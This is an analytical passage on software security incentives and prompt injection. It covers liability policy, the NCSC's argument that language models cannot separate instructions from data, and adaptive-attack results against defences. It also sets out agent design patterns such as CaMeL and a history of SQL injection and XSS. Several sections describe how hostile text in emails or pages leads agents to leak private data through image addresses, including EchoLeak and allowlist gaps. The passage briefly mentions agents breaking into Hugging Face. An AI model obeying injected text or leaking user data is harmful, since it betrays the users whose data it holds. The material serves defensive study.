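A separate EU law on AI liability might have filled some of the gap, but the Commission withdrew its 2022 proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for a new version in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the EU already had enough rules. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Like Amazon in Varian's example, Hugging Face was harmed by a system that somebody else was responsible for controlling.

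### The United States

US policy has moved the other way. President Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable for insecure products. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, March 2026) contains no such plan and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), does not discuss new regulation or increased liability for US companies. It does promise to "address liability", but in a sentence about reducing the burden of regulation, which suggests relief for companies more than new obligations.

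The government has also given up some of its influence as a customer. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the Trump administration reversed an effort to impose stricter security requirements on companies that sell software to federal agencies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says detailed federal IT mandates were withdrawn as a result of a June 2025 executive order. In the launch example, this is like the bank dropping its security review.

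Voluntary promises do not replace these measures. In May 2024 CISA launched a Secure by Design pledge, in which software companies agreed to try to make measurable progress within a year on goals that included reducing whole classes of vulnerability. Companies that fell short faced no legal penalty, so in the example the pledge would not change the 5% share. It could still influence companies through their reputations if customers checked which ones had kept it.

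Congress may go further for the most capable AI systems. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators of both parties for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. The senators argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The proposal as described would not clearly cover an SQL injection in a small connector.

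Anderson could compare US and European banks because each country had its own banks. Software makers usually release one version worldwide, so American users may get safer defaults because of European law. It would be more useful to compare products covered by the EU's design duties with similar products that are not covered. If the economic view is right, flaws and insecure defaults should decline faster in the covered products around December 2027. If both groups improve equally, better tools or better-informed programmers would be the more likely cause.

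### Authors who earn nothing

The economic view does not easily explain insecure free software. Individuals build most MCP servers, and many of them presumably earn nothing from their work. They have no market to win and lose no profit by waiting a month to release, yet they ship the same command injections and path traversals as companies.

A defender of the view can reply that these authors bear even less of the harm than companies do. When their share is close to zero, any effort is enough to discourage checking, even a weekend's work. Publishing early can also bring them users, recognition or a job offer, and a visible feature does more for their reputation than a check that nobody notices. Free software from companies fits the theory more directly. Anthropic's example servers earned no money, but they made its protocol more attractive to developers.

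The reply defends the theory but makes it less useful. Almost every software developer is spared most of the harm, so the theory predicts too little care nearly everywhere and does not easily explain why one product has a flaw and another does not. It also does not easily explain flaws in servers that developers run themselves. These developers risk their own files and have good reason to check the code, so if they leave a path traversal in it, they probably did not know about the flaw or did not notice it.

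Liability would be a poor remedy for these authors, because many would stop publishing. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software that its makers do not monetise, and it gives lighter duties to organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use. A company that builds a free component into a product it sells remains responsible for the product. It is less clear whether a free MCP server from a company that sells access to AI models counts as monetised, because the Act treats software as commercial if it provides a platform through which the maker earns money from other services.

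## The view that prompt injection has no complete fix

Prompt injection may have no complete fix, unlike a path traversal, which the maintainer of a free server can usually repair in an afternoon once someone points it out. If so, even a well-informed maker with safe libraries and full liability would ship agents that hostile text can mislead. David C set out this view for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025.

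### The NCSC's argument

The argument runs in three steps:

1. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows because the underlying systems handle instructions and data differently. Parameterised queries rely on that difference.
2. A language model does only one thing. It reads its whole input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions and a stranger's email go through the same calculation.
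3. A programmer therefore has nowhere inside the model to enforce a rule such as "never obey this part". Labelling the email as data only adds more text, which may influence the prediction but cannot bind it.

David C concludes from this that a complete fix may never exist. That conclusion is less certain than the steps before it, because a model with no built-in boundary might still learn a reliable one. Computer memory has no natural boundary between programs and data either, since it stores both as numbers, but engineers added one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how operating systems keep code in memory that nobody can write to and data in memory that the processor will not run, which stops attacks that insert code as data. The paper treats the same separation in a language model as an open research problem, including how to define it precisely and whether it is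 practical to build a model that provably maintains it.

It is harder to define what counts as an instruction in language than in memory. If a user tells an assistant to do whatever Maria's email asks, some of the email's requests should count as instructions, whereas processors don't require that kind of judgement. The NCSC's argument gives good reason to think that no complete fix exists inside today's models, but it does not prove that one will never exist.

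### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than as code injection. In a confused deputy problem, someone tricks a program into using special privileges that they don't have themselves.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an ordinary confused-deputy flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which can read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The assistant waited for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but it never checked whether the click was real. Another browser extension could therefore forge the click and have the assistant read the user's mail. The repair is straightforward because browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script. By checking that record, the assistant can reject every click forged by a script.

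David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". There is no check for whose wishes a sentence expresses, so the model has to infer this from wording and context, and an attacker can choose the wording.

David C therefore advises designers to assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model can use its tools, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. An online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista produced a simple rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an email assistant that had read a stranger's message would lose access to the user's calendar. That would be safe, but the assistant could no longer tell a stranger who asked when the user was free.

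### Training models to resist

Developers have tried to keep models from following hostile instructions by filtering out suspicious text, marking which parts of the prompt are data, and training models to give trusted instructions priority. If a model almost never followed hostile instructions, it might not need a guaranteed boundary. *AutoDojo* (2026) observes that filters and markings make it harder for hostile text to pass as a legitimate instruction but don't rule it out. Filters can also block innocent text. Researchers measure how often this happens with NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks (*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, 2026).

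*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers out of a model. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. These early results were misleading because researchers had typically tested the defences on fixed lists of known attacks or with weak automated attacks.

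Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt. In the automated attacks, a program proposed an attack, scored the model's response and used the score to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also tried by hand in an online competition. Adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence marked off part of the prompt with special symbols, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had beaten them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took.

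Models have since become much harder to mislead with known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, reports the model's results against both known attacks and an attacker that adapts. The security company Gray Swan ran the first test and supplied the adaptive attacker for the second, a program called Shade that had 200 attempts at each scenario.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
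|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, one attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Known attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Adaptive attacker, coding tasks | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Stronger adaptive attacker, coding tasks | 56.9% | 90.9% |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Adaptive attacker, operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| Attacks on a browser agent | 2.6% | 2.1% |
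| The same, with extra safeguards | 0% | 0% |

Except in the second row, each figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The figures range from zero to nine in ten, so a single success rate means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

Even on one benchmark, the attack success rate depends on which attacks are included. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gave Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. By September, the same model's rate on the test was 4.8%. Anthropic's new report had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, dropped models that recent attack competitions had targeted, and started to include answers from backup models.

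Those backup models complicate the comparison. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the harder coding test, every successful attack counted against Fable 5.1 had actually worked on Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks in them worked. The safeguard against hacking had therefore increased the risk from prompt injection.

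The 2,826 failed attempts are the best evidence that training could come close to solving the problem. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But they were variations on 40 scenarios, and the classifier had already diverted about 64% of the requests. Gray Swan also trains its attacker on earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on new ones, so an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

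The perfect browser results have a similar weakness, because red teamers first developed those attacks against the older Opus 4.7. In Anthropic's defence, a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how a target has set up its agent, and every failed attempt risks discovery. Anthropic considers the stronger coding attacker a stress test rather than a forecast.

Other companies' models did worse on the known attacks. After 15 attempts, the best, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time, and most failed 24% to 53% of the time. Their makers have published few comparable figures. For an earlier generation of models, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts, but that OpenAI and Google had not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, reports that the model matched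 or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Why a 1% failure rate is not a fix

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each independent injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Reducing the success rate to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for the same chance to about 1,000, which automated attackers can easily make if nobody stops them.

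Real attempts are rarely independent, which sometimes helps the defender. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some situations and kept failing in others.

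An attacker who doesn't care which victim they hit has an easier task. As Anthropic points out, they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a 1% success rate, the email would compromise ten of them on average.

Willison writes that in application security, "99% is a failing grade." Passwords and encryption also leave an attacker some chance of guessing correctly, but a designer can calculate that chance and make it as small as necessary. Nasr and colleagues similarly distinguish between a code that no one has enough computing power to break and a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented machines. A model's measured failure rate, by contrast, covers only the attacks that testers thought of, and a better attack can suddenly raise it, as happened when the rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9%.

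A low attack success rate still deters casual attackers and gives a company time to notice the persistent ones. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably need several attempts to get an attack right.

### Putting the separation outside the model

Another approach accepts that hostile text may mislead the model and limits what happens next. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, does this by having the model write a program before it sees any untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, illustrate the idea with an email assistant whose user wants to send the day's schedule to a boss, John Doe. A planning model reads only that request and writes something like this:

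```
events = calendar.read(today)
summary = reader("Turn these into a short list", events)
email.send(to="john.doe@company.com", body=summary)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. On the second line, it passes the calendar entries to another model, the reader, which has no tools. The software stores the reader's answer in `summary` and never passes it to the planning model.

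Suppose a stranger's calendar invitation contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox. The model that reads it may follow the instruction, but it can only produce text. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and the recipient's address is already fixed. The program's structure is set before any untrusted value arrives, as in a parameterised query.

The attacker can still alter what John reads, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that planning ahead doesn't protect against hostile text in the user's own request, such as text pasted from a website.

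A fixed list of steps is not enough when untrusted text supplies something more sensitive than the body of a message. If the user says, "Send Maria the file she asked for," the program has to take the file's name from an email. A forged email could name the payroll file, and every step would still run as planned. CaMeL also tracks how untrusted data moves through the program and can apply a rule before a consequential action, such as allowing the assistant to send Maria only files she can already open.

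Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe CaMeL's approach as one of six patterns. All six require that untrusted text be unable to trigger a harmful action after a model reads it.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Text in the results has no effect on the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads any results | Change the contents of a planned action |
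| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | A model with tools handles untrusted text only through placeholders, which a model without tools fills | Falsify what goes into a placeholder |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a whole program in advance | Change the values the program handles |
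| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as which database query to run |

The third pattern suits the recruiter in David C's example. With it, a hidden line in a CV could still get that candidate an interview, but it could not change another candidate's result or send an email.

These designs make agents less useful because they work by restricting what agents can do. For example, an assistant cannot plan all its steps in advance if the user asks it to work through a list of tasks in a colleague's email. Asking the user to approve each step restores some flexibility, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users approve unsafe actions.

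Later systems try to protect agents while restricting them less. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* describes Fides, which labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. A simple labelling scheme soon becomes too strict, because one untrusted email can cause everything that follows to be labelled untrusted. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more permissive method that lets an agent keep working with untrusted data and blocks only specific dangerous uses of it. The systems DRIFT, ACE and PFI make sure that the agent's main decisions come only from trusted instructions.

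All such guarantees depend on rules that somebody has to write. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* asks where those rules should come from. A bank could pay experts to decide which data may go to whom. Someone who connects a new assistant to a personal inbox probably won't, so the maker's default rules will determine how safe the assistant is.

The defenders of these designs and the NCSC disagree less than they seem to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and David C recommends both their work and Debenedetti's. Both sides agree that the model itself has no complete fix. But a product can have a complete fix for a particular kind of harm if its maker gives up some of the agent's capabilities.

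### Leaking data by loading an image

One such harm, data theft through Markdown images, has recurred in chat products since 2023. Many of these products display Markdown, a text format that specifies an image by its web address. The user's browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears. If hostile text has caused the model to include private data in that address, the request sends the data to whoever runs the site.

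Willison describes the general danger as a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, and the way out is usually the easiest to remove. The maker can block leaks through images by letting the product load them only from a list of trusted sites. Browsers have been able to enforce such a list since the 2010s, and they enforce it even if an attacker has completely misled the model.

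The technique has been public since at least April 2023, when Willison's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* described Roman Samoilenko's demonstration of it against ChatGPT. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Microsoft fixed the same leak in Bing Chat that June, apparently by limiting images to its own sites. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* and *Google Cloud Vertex AI* record two more cases from that year. Willison (2024) reported the leak in GitHub Copilot Chat and listed Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as earlier examples.

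Most dates in this table are those of public accounts, which often came after the fix.

| Product | Date | Limit on images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Reported 8 April 2023, fixed 15 June 2023 | Apparently added in the fix | Embrace The Red |
| ChatGPT | 14 April 2023 | None that stopped the leak | Willison |
| Azure AI Playground | 2023 | Microsoft fixed the leak | Embrace The Red |
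| Google Vertex AI studio | 2023 | Google fixed the leak | Embrace The Red |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 16 June 2024 | Added in the fix | Willison |
| Claude app for iOS | 17 December 2024 | Anthropic fixed the leak | Willison |
| GitLab Duo | 23 May 2025 | Added in the fix | Willison |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | 11 June 2025 | Present, but too wide | Willison |
| Salesforce AgentForce | 26 September 2025 | Present, but included an expired domain | Willison |
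| Google Antigravity | November 2025 | None that stopped the leak | Willison |
| Superhuman | 12 January 2026 | Present, but too wide | Willison |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | 26 May 2026 | Outside images loaded in messages the agent sent to its user | Willison |

The lack of a complete fix for prompt injection explains why a model put private data into an image address, but not why the product then loaded the image. Microsoft had shown by June 2023 that a maker could prevent that. The other explanations fit the second failure better. Loading every image automatically is an unsafe default. OpenAI answered the ChatGPT leak with "won't fix" in 2023, and Google at first described the behaviour in Antigravity as intended, so both companies knew about the leak and accepted it for a time.

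Some companies repeated a mistake they had already fixed in another product. Anthropic had fixed the leak in Claude by the time of the Azure report in 2023, yet it appeared in Claude's iOS app a year later. Microsoft's products appear in the table in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and Microsoft also owns GitHub. Different teams probably built these products, and a fix to one product protects another only if the company builds it into shared code.

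Three of the companies had a list of permitted sites but got it wrong. The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which the security company Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out an organisation's internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft's classifier failed to recognise the email as an attack. Its filter for outside links and images covered one way of writing them in Markdown but missed another. Its list of permitted image sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an address on someone else's behalf, so the data could pass through Teams to the attacker.

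Of the three failures, only the classifier's mistake follows from the nature of language models. The other two were gaps in ordinary code, and a stricter allowlist would have stopped the automatic leak even after the classifier failed. Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025 and knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from a working product, but it was a demonstration by researchers, as the Bing Chat leak had been two years earlier.

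A list of permitted sites is hard to get right because its safety depends on everything those sites host. Superhuman, an email program, allowed images from the site that serves Google Docs. That site also hosts Google Forms, and a form can record whatever a request contains. Salesforce's list still included an expired domain, so researchers registered it and received the data. Both are cases of Kern's problem of distant code, made harder because other companies control some of that code.

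Closing the image route also leaves others open. Anthropic had designed Claude's tool for reading web pages so that the model could not put private data in an address it made up. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul got around this. The tool could follow links on pages it had already read, so a hostile site could offer a choice of links and learn a user's details from the ones Claude followed. Anthropic fixed this without changing the model, by stopping the tool from following such links.

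## What reduced SQL injection and cross-site scripting

Unlike prompt injection, SQL injection and cross-site scripting have reliable fixes, and both became less common on websites after the mid-2000s. Whatever reduced them might also reduce the old flaws in agent software. The usual explanations for the decline are teaching, safer tools and the harm caused by breaches.

The three explanations imply different timing. If teaching reduced the flaws, both should have started to decline within a few years of their first public descriptions, in 1998 and 2000, because the same guides cover both. If safer tools reduced them, the decline should have come when the safe method became the default, possibly at different times for the two flaws, with little change when the method first became available. If breaches reduced them, the decline should have followed expensive attacks and been steepest where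 the software's maker bore the cost.

### How far they fell

Government agencies seem to disagree about how common SQL injection still is. David C of the NCSC writes that attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is now rare in websites. In March 2024, CISA and the FBI called SQL injection a persistent defect in commercial software.

The US agencies were reacting to attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer program from Progress Software. In 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p used an SQL injection flaw in it to steal customers' data. The attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to a count by the security company Emsisoft cited in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

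The table shows rates that two companies have published over many years, measured as the share of sites or applications with at least one flaw. WhiteHat Security tested its customers' live websites, most of which ran code that nobody else used. Veracode analyses its customers' code, mainly without running it.

| Year | SQL injection, live sites | XSS, live sites | SQL injection, code scans |
|---|---|---|---|
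| 2006–07 | about 20% | about 70% | – |
| 2011 | 11% | – | 32% |
| 2012 | 7% | 53% or 55% | – |
| 2014 | 6% | 47% | – |
| 2016 | – | – | 35% |
| 2017 | – | – | 32.2% |
| 2018 | – | – | 27.5% |
| 2020 | – | – | 28% |
| 2022 | – | – | 23.5% |

The live-site figures come from Grossman's *Website Security Statistics Report* (2007), WhiteHat Security's 2015 report of the same name, and Gibson's student paper *SQLi Forever*. The 2015 report gives two values for XSS in 2012. Veracode's figures appear in Dark Reading's *The Long Road to Secure Applications* (2013), Gibson's paper, eWeek, Veracode's *State of Software Security*, and a later Veracode page.

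On live sites, SQL injection fell by about 70% between 2007 and 2014, and XSS by about a third. The size of the fall is approximate because WhiteHat's customer base changed as it grew from hundreds of sites to tens of thousands. The true fall may have been steeper, since better scanners should have raised the later figures. Grossman noted that improved detection had already raised the 2007 rates for both flaws, but he thought the rate for SQL injection was still too low because many sites hid the error messages that reveal it.

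The share of vulnerable sites was already falling by 2011, which is compatible with attacks peaking around 2010. If the number of sites with databases tripled while the vulnerable share halved, attackers would have had 50% more targets.

Code scans show a later and smaller improvement. The share of scanned applications with SQL injection flaws stayed near a third until 2017 and then began to fall. The share with XSS flaws fell only from 49.6% in 2017 to 48.6% in 2018. Code scans flag suspicious code even when an attacker can't reach it, and Gibson estimates that live tests find about a fifth as many SQL injection flaws.

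More recent figures combine several kinds of flaw. Veracode's *2025 State of Software Security* found that the share of applications free of the flaws on the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of web risks, rose from 32% to 52% in five years. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* put that share at 50%, so progress may have stalled. These figures come from companies that pay for scanning, and Veracode's *2024 State of Software Security Report* warns that organisations without it probably have more flaws.

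### Why the rankings rose while the rates fell

Other well-known statistics seem to show SQL injection getting worse. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE database, ranks types of software weakness by the number and severity of the CVEs they cause. Security Magazine reproduces the lists for 2020 and 2021, ITPro's *MITRE publishes the top 25 most dangerous software weaknesses* the list for 2023, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) the ranks for the last two years.

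| Edition | XSS | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1st | 6th |
| 2021 | 2nd | 6th |
| 2023 | 2nd | 3rd |
| 2024 | 1st | 3rd |
| 2025 | 1st | 2nd |

Over roughly the same years, the share of applications in Veracode's data with SQL injection fell. The number of CVEs can rise while that share falls because the count doesn't account for how much software people examined. Suppose researchers find SQL injection in 200 of 1,000 programs one year and in 1,000 of 10,000 the next. The count has risen fivefold, but the rate has halved, from 20% to 10%. Christey and Martin (2007), who studied the types of flaw in the CVE database for MITRE, warned that their data came from "an uncontrolled population".

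MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the 2025 list draws on 39,080 CVEs, with over 3,000 more for XSS and almost 1,000 more for SQL injection than the year before. Helme, in *XSS Ranked #1 Top Threat of 2025 by MITRE and CISA*, counted 7,303 for XSS (about 19% of the total) and 3,758 for SQL injection (about 10%).

Many of the new reports concern plugins for WordPress, a program that runs a large share of the world's websites. According to The Stack, the WordPress security company Patchstack assigned 7,007 CVEs in 2025, far more than Microsoft or Google. Its competitor Wordfence recorded 8,223 WordPress flaws in 2024, about 68% more than in 2023, according to its *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025).

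Most of these plugins have few users. Wordfence claims in *The World’s Leading Quality WordPress Vulnerability Intelligence Provider* (2025) that 73.8% of the flaws Patchstack had published that year were in software with fewer than 1,000 active installations. Wordfence has an interest in belittling Patchstack, its rival, but a CVE counts the same however many users the product has. Plugins probably explain more of the rise in XSS than in SQL injection, which according to Patchstack accounts for less than 10% of plugin flaws.

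A weakness's rank also depends on what happens to the other weaknesses. SQL injection moved up to second place in 2025 partly because the out-of-bounds write, a memory-safety bug, dropped from second to fifth. That drop may be largely due to a change in counting, since MITRE had stopped counting specific types of weakness under broader ones, and three kinds of buffer overflow got their own places on the list.

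The OWASP Top 10, published by a non-profit web security group, measures the share of tested applications that have a flaw, but it groups many flaws together. eWeek's *OWASP Lists Top 10 Most Critical Web Application Risks* (2013) shows injection first and cross-site scripting (XSS) third. OWASP merged the two categories in 2021, according to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026). OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks the combined category fifth, down from third, although it still has more CVEs than any other category. OWASP describes XSS as frequent but low in impact, and SQL injection as infrequent but high in impact.

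That description largely reconciles the NCSC's view with that of CISA and the FBI. David C is writing about websites, where each flaw usually exposes one organisation, while CISA and the FBI are writing about products, where every customer runs the same code. CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used includes only four SQL injections from the CVEs behind MITRE's 2025 list, compared with 20 command injections. But a single SQL injection can do a lot of damage, as the one in MOVEit did.

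### Nine years of public warnings

The 1998 Phrack article explained how to prevent SQL injection, and CERT's 2000 advisory explained how to prevent cross-site scripting. Yet by 2007, about one in five sites WhiteHat tested had an SQL injection flaw, and Grossman thought these sites were probably among the most important and secure on the web.

Public knowledge was clearly not enough, but a hacker magazine and an advisory are not a curriculum, and universities may never have seriously tried to teach the subject. Taylor and Sakharkar found that most leading database textbooks still did not mention SQL injection in 2019. Teaching in schools can therefore hardly have caused the fall, which began more than a decade earlier. Programmers could still have learned from colleagues, security consultants or free guides such as OWASP's, but nobody has measured how many did.

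Impatience with the lack of progress shows in Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, published by MITRE. Christey proposed five tests:

1. Many other developers, including well-known companies, have made the same mistake.
2. Books, articles and free guides explain the problem.
3. The flaw is obvious to anyone who considers how an attacker might behave.
4. The simplest form of the attack works.
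5. Someone could find the flaw within five minutes.

A flaw is unforgivable if it meets the first two tests and at least two of the others. Christey's list of 13 candidates includes SQL injection with a single quotation mark in a login box and XSS with an ordinary script tag. An elaborate XSS attack that gets past an otherwise solid filter might be forgivable. Christey thinks a flaw that meets all five tests suggests that the developer lacked security awareness and did not test the product for security.

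An observation in the same paper fits the tools explanation better. After working on more than 25,000 CVEs, Christey had noticed that most products go through similar phases. Researchers first find obvious flaws in the main features. The maker rushes out patches that fix one input but miss similar ones, and researchers then find variants that get past simple filters. The common flaws disappear only later, typically after the maker has analysed the code systematically or rebuilt it around something like a shared framework for checking input.

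Whole categories of product also go through these phases. In 2007, leading web servers were in the last two phases, while many internet telephone products were in the first two, although the makers of both could read the same articles. This supports the deflationary view of agent flaws, because a new kind of product apparently starts in the early phases regardless of what the rest of the industry has learned. It also suggests that waiting is not enough, since the common flaws went away when somebody reworked the code. Christey described this pattern from experience and did not measure how long each phase lasted.

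NCSC's *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* brings back the phrase as part of an effort to reduce flaws that are trivial to find and keep recurring.

### Available in 2004, standard much later

MySQL added prepared statements in June 2004, and Gibson dates PHP's support for them to the same year. PHP ran a large share of websites, so many web programmers could then have avoided SQL injection completely. But PHP also kept its older MySQL library, which did not support prepared statements, and the project did not start discouraging its use until 2013. For about nine years, beginners could choose either library and get no warning about the unsafe one. PHP 7 removed the older library at the end of 2015.

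Gibson cites an analysis of PHP questions on Stack Overflow in which the share with an SQL injection flaw stayed at about 45% from 2008 onwards, with no drop after 2013. This is some evidence against the view that teaching programmers reduced these flaws, and against the idea that providing a safe function is enough. However, the sample leaves out programmers who had stopped writing queries by hand, because they had no such code to ask about.

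By then, many programmers had indeed stopped. An object-relational mapper is a library that lets a program treat database records as ordinary objects. The phone directory's lookup becomes something like this:

```
person = Employee.find(name=name)
```

An object-relational mapping library writes the SQL itself and passes values as parameters, so programmers don't have to remember to keep the two separate. Hibernate brought this approach to Java in 2001, and the web frameworks Ruby on Rails (2004) and Django (2005) included it from the start. *Awareness for Web Security*, from heise online, credits such libraries, along with prepared statements, for the decline of SQL injection. Programmers can still introduce the flaw, though much less easily, because most of these libraries also accept handwritten queries. Patchstack attributes the SQL injections that remain in WordPress plugins to raw queries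 and misuse of libraries.

Protection against XSS became standard later. Django began escaping text in its page templates by default in 2008, and Rails followed in 2010. React, a popular library for building pages in the browser, has done so since its release in 2013. Before these defaults, programmers usually had to request escaping each time they inserted a value.

Escaping also covers less than a parameterised query does, because a value can end up in several different parts of a page:

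```
<p>{{ comment }}</p>
<a href="{{ website }}">My website</a>
```

In the first line, the template turns the `<` of a hostile script tag into harmless text. In the second, a visitor can enter an address that begins with `javascript:` followed by code. The address may contain no characters that need escaping, so a simple template leaves it unchanged, and the code runs when someone clicks the link. To prevent this, the template has to recognise that the value is a link address and check what kind of address it is.

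Language models have had similar trouble. In tests Veracode published in 2025, AI-written code failed the cross-site scripting check 86% of the time, although other research found that recent models almost always use parameters for simple database lookups. Models have improved since those tests, but the contrast is consistent with the fact that a safe query has one standard form, while safe page output depends on where the text goes.

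### PHP's defaults

PHP's early history shows that a default can create flaws, and that a protective default can fail too. Crosley (2026), in *The Agent Stack Has a 1998 Problem*, compares today's agent software with PHP 3, which came out in June 1998 with a setting called `register_globals` turned on. The setting took every value in a web request and made it a variable in the program. Consider this page:

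```
if (password_is_correct()) { $admin = true; }
if ($admin) { show_salaries(); }
```

If a visitor adds `?admin=1` to the page's address, PHP sets `$admin` before the first line of code runs, and the visitor sees the salaries without a password. The programmer could prevent this by setting `$admin` to false at the top of the page, but the code looks reasonable without that line, and nothing in it shows that the line is necessary.

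PHP turned the setting off by default in version 4.2.0, in April 2002. Programs that relied on it stopped working until someone rewrote them or turned it back on, which remained possible until PHP removed the setting in 2012. Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws the change prevented. PHP's history shows that developers who know a default is dangerous may still need four years to change it and another ten to remove the setting.

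The other default, known as magic quotes, was meant to protect programmers. It put a backslash before every quotation mark in a web request, so that `O'Brien` arrived as `O\'Brien` and the database treated the mark as part of the name. This stopped the textbook attack, but it had several gaps:

- Searches by number were still open to the trick that had defeated Microsoft's automatic quote-doubling in 1998, which needs no quotation marks.
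- Text that reached the query from a file or from the database itself had not come through a web request, so PHP left it unchanged.
- A script tag can work without any quotation marks, so XSS was still possible.

Magic quotes also damaged ordinary text. Sites displayed names with stray backslashes, and programmers wrote code to strip the backslashes out, which undid the protection. Crosley calls the feature a fake form of SQL injection safety. PHP removed it in the same 2012 release.

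Magic quotes failed because PHP changed the text on arrival, before anyone knew where it would be used. A parameterised query protects the text when the program uses it. Microsoft's .NET framework had a similar problem with a filter that checked incoming requests for hostile scripts. Grossman reports that when a researcher found a way around the filter in 2007, sites that had tested clean became vulnerable although nobody had changed their code. Safer defaults therefore help only if they guarantee safety, and a default that only seems to guarantee it can lead programmers to stop checking.

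### What the timing favours

Given the timing, neither public warnings nor the availability of a safe function seems to have been the main cause. SQL injection was still common nine years after the Phrack article and three years after MySQL added prepared statements. Its steepest measured fall came between 2007 and 2012, as frameworks that write the queries were spreading. XSS fell later and by less, and automatic protection against it also arrived later and was less complete.

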